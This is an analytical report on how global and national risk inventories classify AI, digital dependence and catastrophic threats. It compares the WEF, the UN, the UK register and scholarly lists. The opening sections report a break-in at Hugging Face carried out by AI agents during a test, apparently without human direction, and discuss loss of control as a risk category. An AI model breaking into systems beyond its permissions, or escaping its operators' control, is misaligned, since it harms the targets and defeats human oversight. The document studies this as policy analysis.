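For the victim, an attack by AI agents is much like an attack by criminals. In both cases the intruder looks for weak points, uses stolen or guessed credentials where it can, and tries another route if one fails. Defenders need the same monitoring and ability to shut systems down quickly. These similarities favour putting attacks by AI agents in the malicious class.

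But arrest and deterrence, the usual extra tools against malicious threats, work only when a person is behind the attack, so they do nothing to an AI agent. The people who can prevent a repeat are the developers who train, test and contain the system, and they meant no harm. In this respect, the break-in resembles an accidental release of dangerous material from a laboratory.

The British classes work for most risks because intent to harm and the ability to adapt to defences usually occur together. Terrorists have both, while floods have neither. An AI agent can adapt even when nobody intends the harm, so it does not fit fully into either class.

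Whether officials classify an AI event as malicious or accidental also affects its score, because only malicious risks get the shorter, two-year horizon. AI changes at least as quickly as malicious threats do, so two years seems more suitable even for events classified as accidents.

Classifications made for AI handle the case of an agent that breaks into a company on its own somewhat better, but not perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report* puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, so the break-in only partly fits each class. The European code avoids this problem because developers have to assess a model for both cyber offence and loss of control, and the break-in raises questions under both.

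The MIT repository has the most useful scheme for this case because it classifies harms separately by who or what caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment. The repository counts a harm as "intentional" if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, even without malice. The break-in would count as an AI system's action before deployment. Whether it was intentional in this sense depends on what the agents were trying to achieve, and investigators can at least look for evidence of that in the records of the test.

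The UK government could adopt the first two questions without changing the rest of its method. It would then have a class for harm that an AI system causes without a human attacker. This class might hold only one or two scenarios at present, but officials would have to decide which department was responsible for them.

### When people answered the surveys

None of the latest survey results reflects the break-in. The Forum stopped collecting responses in September 2025, the UN in April 2026 and AXA in June. Although the UN and AXA published their reports in the autumn, after the break-in was public knowledge, the news can't have caused the rise in concern about AI. Experts had already put AI first in AXA's survey several weeks before the news broke.

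Those dates also make the surveys harder to compare. The Forum's respondents answered about nine months before AXA's. That gap would matter little for volcanoes, but it is long enough for new AI systems to replace the ones respondents had in mind. The Forum's ranking of AI in 30th place for the next two years is therefore best read as an opinion from the summer of 2025, although it appears in the 2026 report.

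If the next round of surveys shows a further rise, the break-in will be one of several possible causes. Past experience with pandemics and wars suggests some of the increase could fade as news coverage declines. A rise that lasted several years would be better evidence that people had changed their minds about the danger.

Publishers could help by printing the survey dates beside every ranking. They could also repeat a few questions on fast-changing risks mid-year, which would cost much less than a full survey.

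### Should AI be a risk or a driver?

The Forum treats AI as both a risk and a driver of risk, which shows how hard it is to choose between the two. It lists adverse outcomes of AI as a risk and counts technological acceleration among its structural forces. In its 2026 report, the Forum writes that AI has changed from a frontier technology into a "systemic force", which by its own definitions sounds more like a driver than a risk.

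The main argument for treating AI as a driver is that it usually does harm through another threat. If a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, people die of an infectious disease. Health officials need vaccines, hospital beds and protective equipment whatever software the group used, so a separate plan for "an AI catastrophe" would add nothing to the plan for a pandemic. The same is true of an attack on a power grid, because engineers have to restore the electricity whether or not the attackers used AI.

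Listing both can also lead to double counting. Suppose that over some period the chance of a severe pandemic is 10% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%, and that both figures include the same 2 percentage points for a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help. Adding the two entries gives 13%, but the chance of at least one of them is about 11%. The error grows as AI becomes involved in more of the other risks.

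Listing a driver can also show that several disasters may become more likely at the same time, which separate entries do not show. In this invented example, there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI tools become widely available. If they do, an engineered pandemic and a crippling cyberattack each become six times as likely, though neither makes the other more likely.

| | Tools spread (20% chance) | Tools do not spread (80% chance) | Overall |
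|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Crippling cyberattack | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Both | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

An official who saw only the two overall figures of 2% and assumed that the events were unrelated would multiply them and get a 0.04% chance of both. The real chance is twice that, 0.08%. If a government could address the shared cause by stopping the tools from spreading, it would halve the risk of each disaster and cut the chance of both to an eighth, or 0.01%.

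The main argument against classifying AI only as a driver of other risks concerns how institutions handle drivers. Rankings leave drivers out, so they get less attention. A department responsible for pandemics will prepare for a pandemic, but it has no authority over the companies that develop AI. If AI appears only as a paragraph in the description of every other risk, each department can assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

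An inventory that treats AI purely as a driver also has no category for loss of control. An AI-designed virus can be listed under pandemics, but, as the mapping showed, an AI system that people cannot shut down fits under no other threat. The classification scheme would therefore exclude the danger that AI specialists consider distinctive, without anyone having argued that the danger was small.

A reasonable compromise is to narrow the AI entry. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord limits it to systems that do not share human values, and counts an engineered pandemic as a pandemic even if AI helped to cause it. The general inventories could likewise replace their broad AI entry with one on loss of control, and record AI as a driver of war, disease, cyberattacks, unemployment and misinformation. Respondents would then know what they were scoring, and most of the overlap between entries would disappear.

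This would prevent the Forum and the UN from comparing their results with earlier years, just as concern about AI is changing fastest. Many respondents know little about loss of control and might give it a low score for that reason, and journalists would then report that experts had stopped worrying about AI. The organisers could reduce these problems by running the old and new entries side by side for one edition.

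Gradual loss of control would also remain difficult to list. If people slowly hand over decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster and cheaper, there may never be a day when anyone could say that control was lost. An inventory of events would miss this, and survey respondents asked when the risk will materialise would give confused answers. The UK's two lists are better suited to it than most. The register could include a scenario for sudden loss of control, with the usual estimates of likelihood and impact, and the chronic list could cover the gradual version.

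The sudden scenario would be hard to write because officials have no past disaster to work from and the developers hold much of the technical evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face gives officials at least one documented event to start with. They could ask what would have happened if the target had been a hospital network or an electricity company, how long the operators would have taken to notice, and who would have had the authority to switch the agents off.

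## How dependence on digital systems is listed and classified

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all those running Windows. The outage affected airlines, businesses, transport networks and public services, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age* notes that the cause was a bug, not an attack.

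This event helps to separate three things that inventories often merge. An attack is a deliberate attempt to steal data or stop a system from working. An accidental failure is an unintended breakdown, such as a bug, a fire in a data centre or a cut cable. Cyber dependency is the reliance of essential services on digital systems, which allows an attack or a failure to spread to everyone who uses them.

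CrowdStrike's bug was an accident, and it had global effects because so many organizations depended on the company's software. The same bug in a product with a few hundred customers would not have made the news. An attacker who controlled CrowdStrike's updates could have reached the same computers, and might have destroyed data as well as crashing them. Disaster planners would call the bug and the attack hazards, and the dependence a vulnerability.

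Attacks, accidents and dependence call for different measures. Deterrence helps only against attackers. Software companies can prevent accidents by testing updates on a few machines first. To reduce its dependence, an airline or hospital needs a second supplier or a way to keep operating without the system.

The table shows where the main inventories put each of the three.

| Inventory | Attack | Accidental failure | Dependency |
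|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Cyber insecurity | Disruptions to critical infrastructure | No entry |
| United Nations | Breakdown in cybersecurity | No general entry | No entry |
| UK register, 2026 | Several cyber attack scenarios | Digital resilience failure; disruption of data infrastructure | No entry |
| UK chronic risks, 2025 | Changes in cyber security threats | No entry | Reliance on digital platforms; dominance of global technology companies |
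| Stauffer and colleagues, 2023 | Hazards of internet-connected devices | Infrastructure disruption, which also covers attacks | No entry |

### From "cyber dependency" to "cyber insecurity"

In its reports of the later 2010s, the World Economic Forum listed a trend it called "rising cyber dependency", meaning the growth of digital connections between people, things and organisations. It listed cyberattacks and the breakdown of critical information infrastructure as two separate risks. Respondents to the survey for the 2020 report ranked infrastructure breakdown sixth for impact and cyberattacks eighth.

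The trend has no direct successor in the Forum's current scheme. Technological acceleration, one of the scheme's four structural forces, describes how fast technology develops, not how much people rely on it. A hospital that moves its records to a distant data centre becomes more dependent on digital systems even if the technology is ten years old.

The World Economic Forum called its entry for cyberattacks "cyber insecurity" in its 2024 report and "cyber espionage and warfare" in its 2025 report. It returned to "cyber insecurity" in the 2026 report to "update and clarify the risk for respondents". "Cyber insecurity" is the better name, because "espionage and warfare" suggests attacks by governments and leaves out the criminal gangs behind most ransomware.

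Under these names, the risk ranked fourth for severity over the next two years in the 2024 report, fifth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. A fall of one place a year is weak evidence of declining concern when the wording changed twice.

The Forum made a more important change in 2023, when it moved disruptions to critical infrastructure from the technological group to the economic one. This was reasonable, since a port or power station can fail because of a strike or a storm. But the move put attacks and failures in separate groups, so someone who looks through the Forum's technological risks will now find cyberattacks but not accidents like the one in July 2024.

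In one part of the survey for its 2024 report, the World Economic Forum gave respondents even less chance to express concern about accidents. It asked them to choose up to five of 20 possible causes of a global crisis in the year ahead. The options included "cyberattacks" and "attacks on critical infrastructure" but not accidental breakdowns, although the nuclear and biological options covered both accidents and deliberate acts. Anyone worried about a faulty update, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage nine months after the survey closed, had to write it in under "Other".

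### The UN's entry on cybersecurity

The United Nations has a narrower entry, a breakdown in cybersecurity, which the first edition of its report defined as a widespread failure to protect digital systems and data "from unauthorized access, attacks, malicious use and exploitation". Each of these involves someone who intends harm or lacks authorization, so the definition excludes the July 2024 outage, even though a security product caused it.

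The UN describes the technological group more broadly than this entry, saying that it covers risks from "reliance on technology", including risks to the availability of infrastructure and services. None of the group's four entries deals with a service that simply stops working. The entry on space-based events, in the environmental group, mentions one cause of such failures, solar storms that disrupt satellites and power grids.

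Concern about cybersecurity rose in the second survey. Xinhua reports that a cybersecurity breakdown climbed seven places in the ranking of how soon each risk would occur. It ranked 26th for how ready multilateral institutions are to deal with it, and respondents placed all four technological risks among the seven for which these institutions are least prepared.

The low score for readiness is plausible, because private companies own most of the systems and international bodies have little power to make them carry out repairs. Respondents may also have scored readiness low because governments attack one another's computers and have little wish to cooperate. That reason applies much less to accidents, so an entry for accidental failure might have scored higher.

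### The new British entries

The UK government added five entries on digital systems to its 2026 register, more than in any other area it highlighted. Three are attacks and two are failures. The likelihoods and impacts of the attacks come from Infosecurity Magazine, and those of the failures come from the grid in the government's guide.

| New entry | Type | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
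| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attack | 5% to 25% over two years | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Attack | 5% to 25% over two years | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Attack | 5% to 25% over two years | Moderate |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | Accidental failure | 5% to 25% over five years | Significant |
| Digital resilience failure | Accidental failure | 5% to 25% over five years | Significant |

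All five risks fall in the same band of likelihood, but that likelihood is assessed over different periods. Assuming the risk is constant over time, each attack has about a 3% to 13% chance of happening in a given year, compared with 1% to 6% for each accidental failure. By the government's figures, attacks of this size are probably more frequent than accidental failures, but the failures do more damage.

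The difference in damage comes largely from how officials wrote the scenarios. In the data infrastructure scenario, attackers break into one or more shared data centres and steal information. Up to 200 people die, up to 400 are injured, and the cost reaches hundreds of millions of pounds. Services return within days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. In the water scenario, destructive software leaves a single company unable to see or control its equipment, and recovery could take several months. The worst effects of an attack on police systems would last several days, although some disruption could continue for months.

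A digital resilience failure affects many organisations at once. It could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, and stop smartphones from working. The government based the entry on lessons from the July 2024 outage, but the scenario is much worse than it, since most phones worked normally during that outage.

Officials seem unsure how bad such a failure would be. Infosecurity Magazine reports that their assessment ranges from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, so the point on the grid is presumably a central estimate. The labels for these scores can also confuse readers, since the magazine calls a 5% to 25% chance "highly unlikely" while the government's guide labels the same band "High".

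Earlier editions also included accidental digital failures, but in particular industries. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, one edition put the likelihood of a technological failure in critical financial infrastructure above 25%, higher than that of the cyberattacks it listed. Officials thought an attack on the electricity network could be catastrophic, but they gave all cyberattacks a single combined score, which did not show how much worse that attack would be than the others.

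The British entries on space services separate causes the most. Deliberate disruption of satellites by a hostile state, an accident that disables them, and damage from a solar storm each have their own entry, and all three are in the same square of the grid as a digital resilience failure. Separate entries help the teams that deal with hostile states, engineering and space weather. But a farmer or pilot who relies on satellite navigation mainly needs to know what to do when the signal disappears, and that is the same in all three cases.

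### Dependency as a chronic risk

The UK government covers digital dependence itself in its companion list of chronic risks. One entry covers the increasing reliance on digital platforms, and another covers the "dominance of global technology companies and concentration of risk". The government also names end-to-end encryption as a chronic risk but has not published an assessment because the analysis is still under review.

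Cloud computing, in which organisations rent computing power and storage from a specialist company, is a clear example of concentration. BAE Systems, a defence and technology company, cites data from the regulator Ofcom showing that two companies account for over 70% of the UK's cloud infrastructure. A hospital, a bank and a supermarket might each have a sensible backup plan without realising that all three plans depend on the same supplier.

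A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, argues that official inventories of critical infrastructure handle dependence on digital systems badly because they list utilities and physical assets. Its example is Cloudflare, a company that many websites rely on for security and speed. A fault at Cloudflare can take down a significant part of the internet. A flaw in React, a free software tool for building websites, can disrupt Cloudflare, but an inventory of utilities and physical assets would be unlikely to include React.

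The British government has moved some way towards this view. In 2024 it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the same status as water and energy. But in a policy paper on its plans to regulate data centres, it acknowledged that, despite this status, they had no minimum requirements for cyber security or for staying in operation during a disruption.

In April 2026, four MPs asked for the main register to include risks from the country's lack of digital sovereignty as well, meaning control over the digital systems it relies on (Berry 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*). The register covers events, so officials could only include this as a specific scenario, such as a foreign supplier suddenly cutting off a service. None of the additions the government highlighted in July describes such a scenario.

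The 2026 edition contains a precedent from another industry. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the government removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK had become less reliant on them. It did so even though Russia was no less likely to cut them off. Replacing a cloud supplier would probably be harder than replacing a source of gas, because years of records and software may work only on the old system.

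### Infrastructure and connected devices in the 2023 screening

Two of the ten hazards that Stauffer and colleagues identified as possible causes of global catastrophe are at least partly digital. Their entry on infrastructure disruption focuses on the internet and communication networks, but also covers power grids and pipelines. The causes they list include worn-out components, human error, malicious software, power cuts and solar flares. They therefore define the hazard by what fails, and treat an attack as one possible cause.

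The entry on internet-connected devices is mainly about attacks. Billions of objects, from medical equipment to parts of the electricity system, now connect to the internet, and many are poorly protected. An attacker can take over large numbers of them and use them to flood other systems with traffic. Stauffer and colleagues also mention solar storms as a danger to these devices.

They explain little about how either hazard could become a global catastrophe. They warn that connected devices could lead to "significant cybersecurity crises", a much smaller harm than the death of a tenth of humanity. The most plausible route they give is that hackers might interfere with security systems and escalate a conflict, but then the war would cause most of the deaths.

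### What *When digital systems fail* adds

*When digital systems fail* (2026) covers how a failure spreads in much more detail. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, published it with the UN disaster-risk office and the French university Sciences Po. It deals mainly with unintended failures, because cyberattacks already get a lot of attention. It groups the systems at risk into power grids, undersea cables, satellites and data centres, and describes three invented disasters hour by hour or day by day.

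In the most severe of these, a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 hits the Earth:

1. Monitors see the storm coming 16 to 20 hours ahead. A few electricity companies reduce the load on their equipment, but most organisations do nothing.
2. Two hours after it arrives, satellite navigation becomes unreliable. Air traffic slows, and banks reject payments because they use satellite signals to record the order of transactions.
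3. Between four and eight hours after arrival, electrical currents from the storm damage transformers, the large devices that change the voltage of electricity. Blackouts follow the storm across the map, and data centres begin to run out of backup power.
4. Over the next three days, people try to work by hand and often cannot. Hospital staff cannot find patients' records, and bank branches have too little cash.
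5. Recovery takes months, because each new transformer takes 12 to 18 months to make and nobody keeps a strategic reserve.

The other two scenarios begin with a heatwave that overheats data centres and an undersea event that cuts several cables. In the heatwave, every early problem is too small to trigger an official alert. By the sixth day, mobile coverage in the city centre has dropped to 12% of normal, and the authorities cannot send a warning because the warning system relies on the same equipment.

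The scenarios identify dependencies that a planner could check for, such as a city's emergency alerts running from the same data centre as its hospital records, though the timings are illustrative and the scenarios assume a good deal of bad luck. ITU also cites research that attributes up to 89% of the service disruptions from natural hazards to knock-on effects rather than direct damage.

ITU is less convincing when it says that cyberattacks are usually obvious while accidental failures stay hidden. Spies can remain in a network unnoticed for months, and the accidental failure of 19 July 2024 was obvious within minutes because millions of computers showed blue error screens. It was harder to tell that day whether an attack had caused it.

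### Why scholars leave it out

Toby Ord's table of existential risks and both lists from the Global Challenges Foundation omit digital failure, and RAND's assessment has no chapter on it. Stauffer and colleagues' summary of the academic literature on global catastrophe includes volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear weapons, AI and climate change, but not cyberattacks or outages.

The simplest explanation is that these lists concentrate on mass death, and a computer failure kills people only indirectly, for example by cutting off power or clean water. No outage so far has killed close to a million people. For scholars who focus on extinction, it also matters that an outage leaves farmland, buildings and human knowledge intact, and that even a very severe one would leave billions of people who could rebuild.

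Classification also affects whether dependence on digital systems appears as a separate risk. A cyberattack that caused a false warning of incoming missiles would appear under nuclear war, and AI agents that attacked a power grid could appear under AI. Avin and colleagues classify the internet as one of the routes by which harm spreads, not as a separate disaster. Scholars may also give the subject less attention because they feel that a field with its own large industry doesn't need their help.

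Under American law, a long digital collapse could more easily count as a catastrophic threat, because it could qualify as a systemic failure of critical infrastructure even if the death toll remained fairly low. But Congress did not include digital collapse among the examples it gave RAND to work from.

### How a digital collapse could become a catastrophe

The case for including digital collapse starts with electricity. The UK government expects that a total power failure would quickly cut off water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. Each failure makes the others harder to repair. Engineers need communications to restart a power grid, communications need electricity, and backup generators need fuel that arrives by road from depots with electric pumps.

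Food shortages would follow within days. Shops hold little stock because computers manage what suppliers deliver and when, and customers without cash could not pay for what remained. Ports, refrigerated warehouses and many farms also rely on digital systems. The British government says that if the water supply failed for weeks, it might have to consider moving people to places that still had water.

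Puerto Rico gives a rough idea of the possible death toll. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of the island had no electricity for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first few months, about 0.09% of the population. The same proportion of the world's population would be about 7 million, not far below the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as a clear case of a global catastrophe.

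This comparison could be wrong in either direction. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the power cut did not cause all the deaths. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from elsewhere, which nobody could send in a worldwide collapse.

### Why most failures end quickly

Sceptics can point out that almost every digital failure so far has been short. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in less than an hour and a half, and about 97% of the affected systems were working again within a week. The update had not damaged the computers themselves, and software is unusually easy to repair because everyone can copy a correction once someone has written it. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal cut off phone and internet services across both countries, but engineers restored nearly all of the power by the following morning.

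Digital systems are also more varied than they look. The July 2024 outage affected only computers running Windows, and only a minority of those. An attacker who wanted to disable all digital systems would need to find weaknesses in thousands of different products and exploit them at nearly the same time.

People can also cope for quite a while without the internet. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption cut the only undersea cable between Tonga and the rest of the world, and the country went five weeks without a normal connection. No famine or similar disaster followed, but Tonga had a functioning government and help from abroad, and its economy relied less on digital systems than Singapore's or London's does.

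The record may also make sceptics too confident, because it contains only past failures. *HMT report the value of resilience*, a law firm's summary on Regulation Tomorrow of a July 2026 Treasury report, says that cyber incidents are "no longer confined to short-lived technical outages" and can do lasting damage to a company's profits. Such losses are still far less serious than a global catastrophe.

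### What the loss models suggest

Several studies estimate the cost of large digital and electrical failures, and most of the estimates are well below the $10 trillion loss that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as an example of a global catastrophe. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the July 2024 outage cost the 500 largest American companies, apart from Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published studies of much worse events, two of them with researchers at the University of Cambridge.

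| Event | Estimated loss | Share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 outage, large American companies only | $5.4 billion | 0.05% |
| Cyberattack on the power grid in the north-eastern United States (2015 study) | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | 2% to over 10% |
| Severe solar storm, North America only (2013 study) | $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion | 6% to 26% |
| Cyberattack on a major payments system, worldwide over five years (2023 study) | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | 22% to 160% |

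Only the most extreme version of the payments attack passes the threshold. The solar storm might also pass it if the estimate covered the whole world. North America produced about a quarter of world output in 2013, so if other regions had proportionate losses, the upper estimate would rise to almost $11 trillion. That is probably too high, because countries near the equator would be less exposed, but it doesn't account for the growth in digital dependence since 2013.

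These are estimates of money lost in scenarios the modellers chose, and they are of little use for estimating deaths. ITU warns that most economic studies count direct losses, such as missed transactions, and leave out many knock-on effects. It concludes that planners still lack reliable models of how deeply societies depend on digital infrastructure. The true losses could therefore be higher, although estimates can also be too high if modellers assume that people will not adapt.

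The probabilities are also uncertain. ITU cites estimates of the chance of a storm like the one in 1859 that range from under 2% to about 12% over the next decade, equivalent to between 1% and 6% over five years. The UK government's band for severe space weather is 5% to 25% for the same period, so officials are either more pessimistic than most of the researchers or considering a milder storm.

### Broken software and broken equipment

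Much of the disagreement depends on whether a failure destroys equipment. If only software stops working, engineers can usually restore it in days or weeks, and a global catastrophe seems very unlikely. If hundreds of large power transformers burn out, the length of the crisis depends on how quickly a few factories can replace them. A solar storm could do this kind of damage. A cyberattack might too, by making machines run in ways that wreck them, but doing this across several continents would be far harder than crashing computers.

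Even then, the death toll would be far below the highest thresholds. Stauffer and colleagues use a threshold of 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million deaths and over a hundred times the number that the comparison with Puerto Rico suggests. Killing that many people would probably require a long famine, and governments would have months to ration food, repair the most important equipment and move supplies by simpler means.

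Digital failure is perhaps more dangerous as part of another disaster than on its own. During a severe pandemic, a long outage could stop hospitals from sharing records and suppliers from delivering medicines. After a large volcanic eruption, an outage could stop governments from organising food shipments in the year people most needed them.

The other major uncertainty is how well people would manage without computers. ITU argues that many organisations have lost the skills and equipment to do so, and that even those with a manual backup rarely test it. Governments can measure this. According to IBTimes UK, the UK plans a home defence exercise in 2027 in which ministers and hundreds of officials will respond to simulated cyber and other security threats over several days. The exercise should show whether departments can still reach one another when their systems fail, but it will be too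 short to show whether a city could feed itself in the third week of a failure.

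## Where the inventories overlap and what they leave out

Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) reviewed 31 books and seven reports to find the threats they mention most often. According to Existential Crunch, eight stood out: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Existential Crunch's author thinks these should probably count as the main global catastrophic risks.

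The table compares Sepasspour's list of eight threats with six other global lists. "Own" means that a threat has its own entry, "bundled" means that it shares an entry with other threats, and "driver" means that the compilers treat it as making other risks worse.

| Threat | Forum, 2026 | UN | Stauffer and colleagues | Willis and colleagues | Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Ord | Sepasspour |
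|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Bundled | Bundled | Own | Own | Bundled | Own | Own |
| Natural pandemic | Own | Own | Bundled | Bundled | Absent | Own | Own |
| Engineered pandemic | Bundled | Bundled | Bundled | Bundled | Bundled | Own | Own |
| Climate change | Driver | Own | Driver | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Ecological collapse | Own | Own | Absent | Absent | Own | Own | Own |
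| Asteroids | Bundled | Bundled | Absent | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Supervolcanoes | Bundled | Bundled | Own | Own | Absent | Own | Own |
| AI | Own | Bundled | Driver | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Digital failure | Bundled | Own | Bundled | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Misinformation | Own | Own | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Economic crisis | Own | Own | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

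Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and AI appear in all seven lists in some form, but no threat has its own entry in every list. Some of the table's cells also mark a threat as listed when the entry only partly matches it. The UN's climate entry is about inaction, its digital entry covers only attacks, and the Global Challenges Foundation includes AI only in military decisions. Stauffer and colleagues do list environmental degradation, but only when armed conflict causes it.

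The two surveys differ from most of the other lists in the bottom three rows. Forum and UN respondents rate nuclear weapons alongside economic crises and misinformation, which the scholars and the American assessment leave out.

A wider sample gives a different set of common threats. World Academy of Art and Science's *The Risk Landscape Chart* covers 37 reports and 11 books, many of them from insurers, banks, consultancies and intelligence agencies. It lists geopolitical instability, weak cybersecurity, climate change and AI as examples of threats that appear consistently in many of them. Only climate change and AI are among Sepasspour's eight. Emphasis also varies with the publisher's business. For example, one insurer's 2025 list includes lawsuits over plastics.

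### How bundling changes the overlap

A simple way to measure agreement between two lists is to divide the number of threats they share by the number that appear in either:

overlap = shared threats ÷ threats in either list

All six threats on the American list by Willis and colleagues are also among Sepasspour's eight. The other two are biotechnology and ecological collapse.

The American list does cover some biotechnology, since its pandemic entry includes synthetic biology, as AEI notes. Merging Sepasspour's entries for biotechnology and pandemics would raise the overlap to 86%. Merging ecological collapse with climate change as well would make the lists identical.

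| Grouping | Shared | In either list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Biotechnology merged with pandemics | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Ecological collapse also merged with climate change | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Merging biotechnology with pandemics is reasonable, although biotechnology could also cause harm without a human pandemic, such as by causing a crop disease. Merging ecosystem collapse with climate change is harder to defend, because overfishing, pollution and deforestation could ruin an ecosystem without any warming.

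The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 list is even more sensitive to grouping. Under strict matching, only three of its five entries (climate change, ecological collapse and asteroids) match any of Sepasspour's eight, an overlap of 30%. If military AI counts as AI, and weapons of mass destruction count as both nuclear weapons and biotechnology, the five entries cover six of the eight threats, an overlap of 75%.

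A single percentage therefore means little unless whoever calculated it explains which entries they matched. Grouping can also change how large a type of threat looks. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) gives natural processes one of its seven headings. Sepasspour lists asteroids and supervolcanoes separately, so natural threats take up more of that list even though nobody has found them more dangerous.

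### What national assessments cover

National assessments differ from one another much more than the scholarly lists do. Existential Crunch compares five countries and finds that Switzerland has the most thorough coverage, with AI, climate change, near-Earth objects, geomagnetic storms, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. The UK covers most of these but not near-Earth objects. The Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada cover fewer, and only climate change and pandemics appear in all five. The comparison predates the UK's 2026 register, which added several digital failures, and other details may have changed because governments revise these documents often.

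Boyd and Wilson are much more critical in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*. They looked at five national assessments and found "omission of almost all the largest scale risks". They got the same impression from Kevin Kohler's comparison of nine European countries.

Both accounts can be right, because an entry may have the same name as a global threat but describe a much smaller event. For example, Boyd and Wilson report that Swiss officials put the chance of a volcanic eruption affecting their country at 1 in 70,000, while British officials gave a range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4. The British figure very likely describes an ordinary eruption that sends ash or gas over the UK, because supereruptions are far too rare to fit it. Norwegian officials came closer to the global danger, with one sentence on how a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but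 they didn't consider what that would do to the world.

Pandemic entries have a similar problem. COVID-19 has already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most national assessments, although it killed less than 0.6% of those infected. The UK is an exception because its current scenario involves far more deaths than COVID-19 caused there.

Officials in different countries can also disagree about a danger they share. CSS's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, the published version of Kohler's study, covers electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. It found notable differences between countries' estimates of likelihood and impact, even though neighbouring countries face closely related risks.

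A government may have studied a threat that its national assessment omits. Canada's assessment has limited coverage, but the Government of Canada (2023) published a foresight paper on existential risks that described nuclear war and climate change as apparently growing more likely or more intense. The following year, its foresight unit included world war and ecosystem collapse among 35 possible disruptions. Inclusion in the national assessment probably matters more, though, because a foresight paper usually carries no budget or duty to prepare.

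### What UN documents mention

Nuclear war's 69% share of UN discussions of human survival is based on few mentions. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) found only 97 explicit mentions of existential risks in the UN's digital library. Of these, 67 were about nuclear war, and the remaining 30 were about all other threats or existential risk in general.

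The search used phrases such as "human survival" and "global catastrophe", along with the names of particular threats. A health official could write at length about influenza without calling it a threat to human survival, so the result doesn't measure how much work the UN does on each subject. It does suggest that diplomats were used to thinking about nuclear war in these terms, but not about newer dangers.

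Boyd and Wilson wanted the UN to give AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes the kind of attention it already gave nuclear war and near-Earth objects. By 2024 the UN's risk survey had entries that at least partly covered the first three. Supervolcanoes still shared an entry with earthquakes and storms.

Academic research has almost the opposite imbalance. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues sorted publications on global catastrophic and existential risk into ten clusters by the references they share. AI, climate change and pandemics each have a cluster, with AI receiving the most emphasis and climate change a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. It has a large literature, but much of it doesn't use the terms that Jehn and colleagues searched for.

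### Why threats go missing

A high threshold explains some of the empty cells in the table, such as those for misinformation and digital failure, but it explains the absence of economic crises less well. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 might have cost the United States alone more than $10 trillion in lost output, enough to meet Bostrom and Ćirković's economic threshold. Scholars who cite their thresholds seem in practice to apply the one for deaths and overlook the one for economic losses.

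Many governments look less than five years ahead and exclude low-probability events. Boyd and Wilson argue that a short horizon doesn't justify excluding them. By their estimates, several existential risks have a higher expected death toll than all the risks that national assessments commonly include, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. The probabilities behind those estimates are very uncertain, but so are some that governments already use.

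Recent experience can also narrow officials' view of the future. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2025) notes that counterterrorism still dominated the agendas of many national security agencies on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some countries have an institution to look further ahead. An opinion article from the University of Cambridge praises one of these, the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, which acts as a think tank on long-term questions.

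A national government mainly counts harm to its own people, which can make a global threat look small. An asteroid that could devastate a city hits the Earth about once a century. The UK covers roughly 0.05% of the planet's surface, so one should hit the country about once in 200,000 years. That low rate is a reason to leave asteroids out, but one 3 kilometres across could ruin British harvests wherever it landed. Switzerland includes near-Earth objects even though it has about a sixth of the UK's area, so the UK's small size can't explain why it leaves them out.

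An institution's purpose can narrow its list in the same way. The US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment covered environmental change and health security. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the 2025 edition was narrower, concentrating on crime, terrorism, cyberattacks and hostile states.

**Secrecy.** When a government publishes no entry on a threat such as an engineered pandemic, outsiders often can't tell whether it has ignored the danger or has a detailed classified plan. Secrecy also hinders planners, who can't use a document they don't know about. Boyd and Wilson report that even local authorities, who are among the intended readers, are often unaware of their country's risk register.

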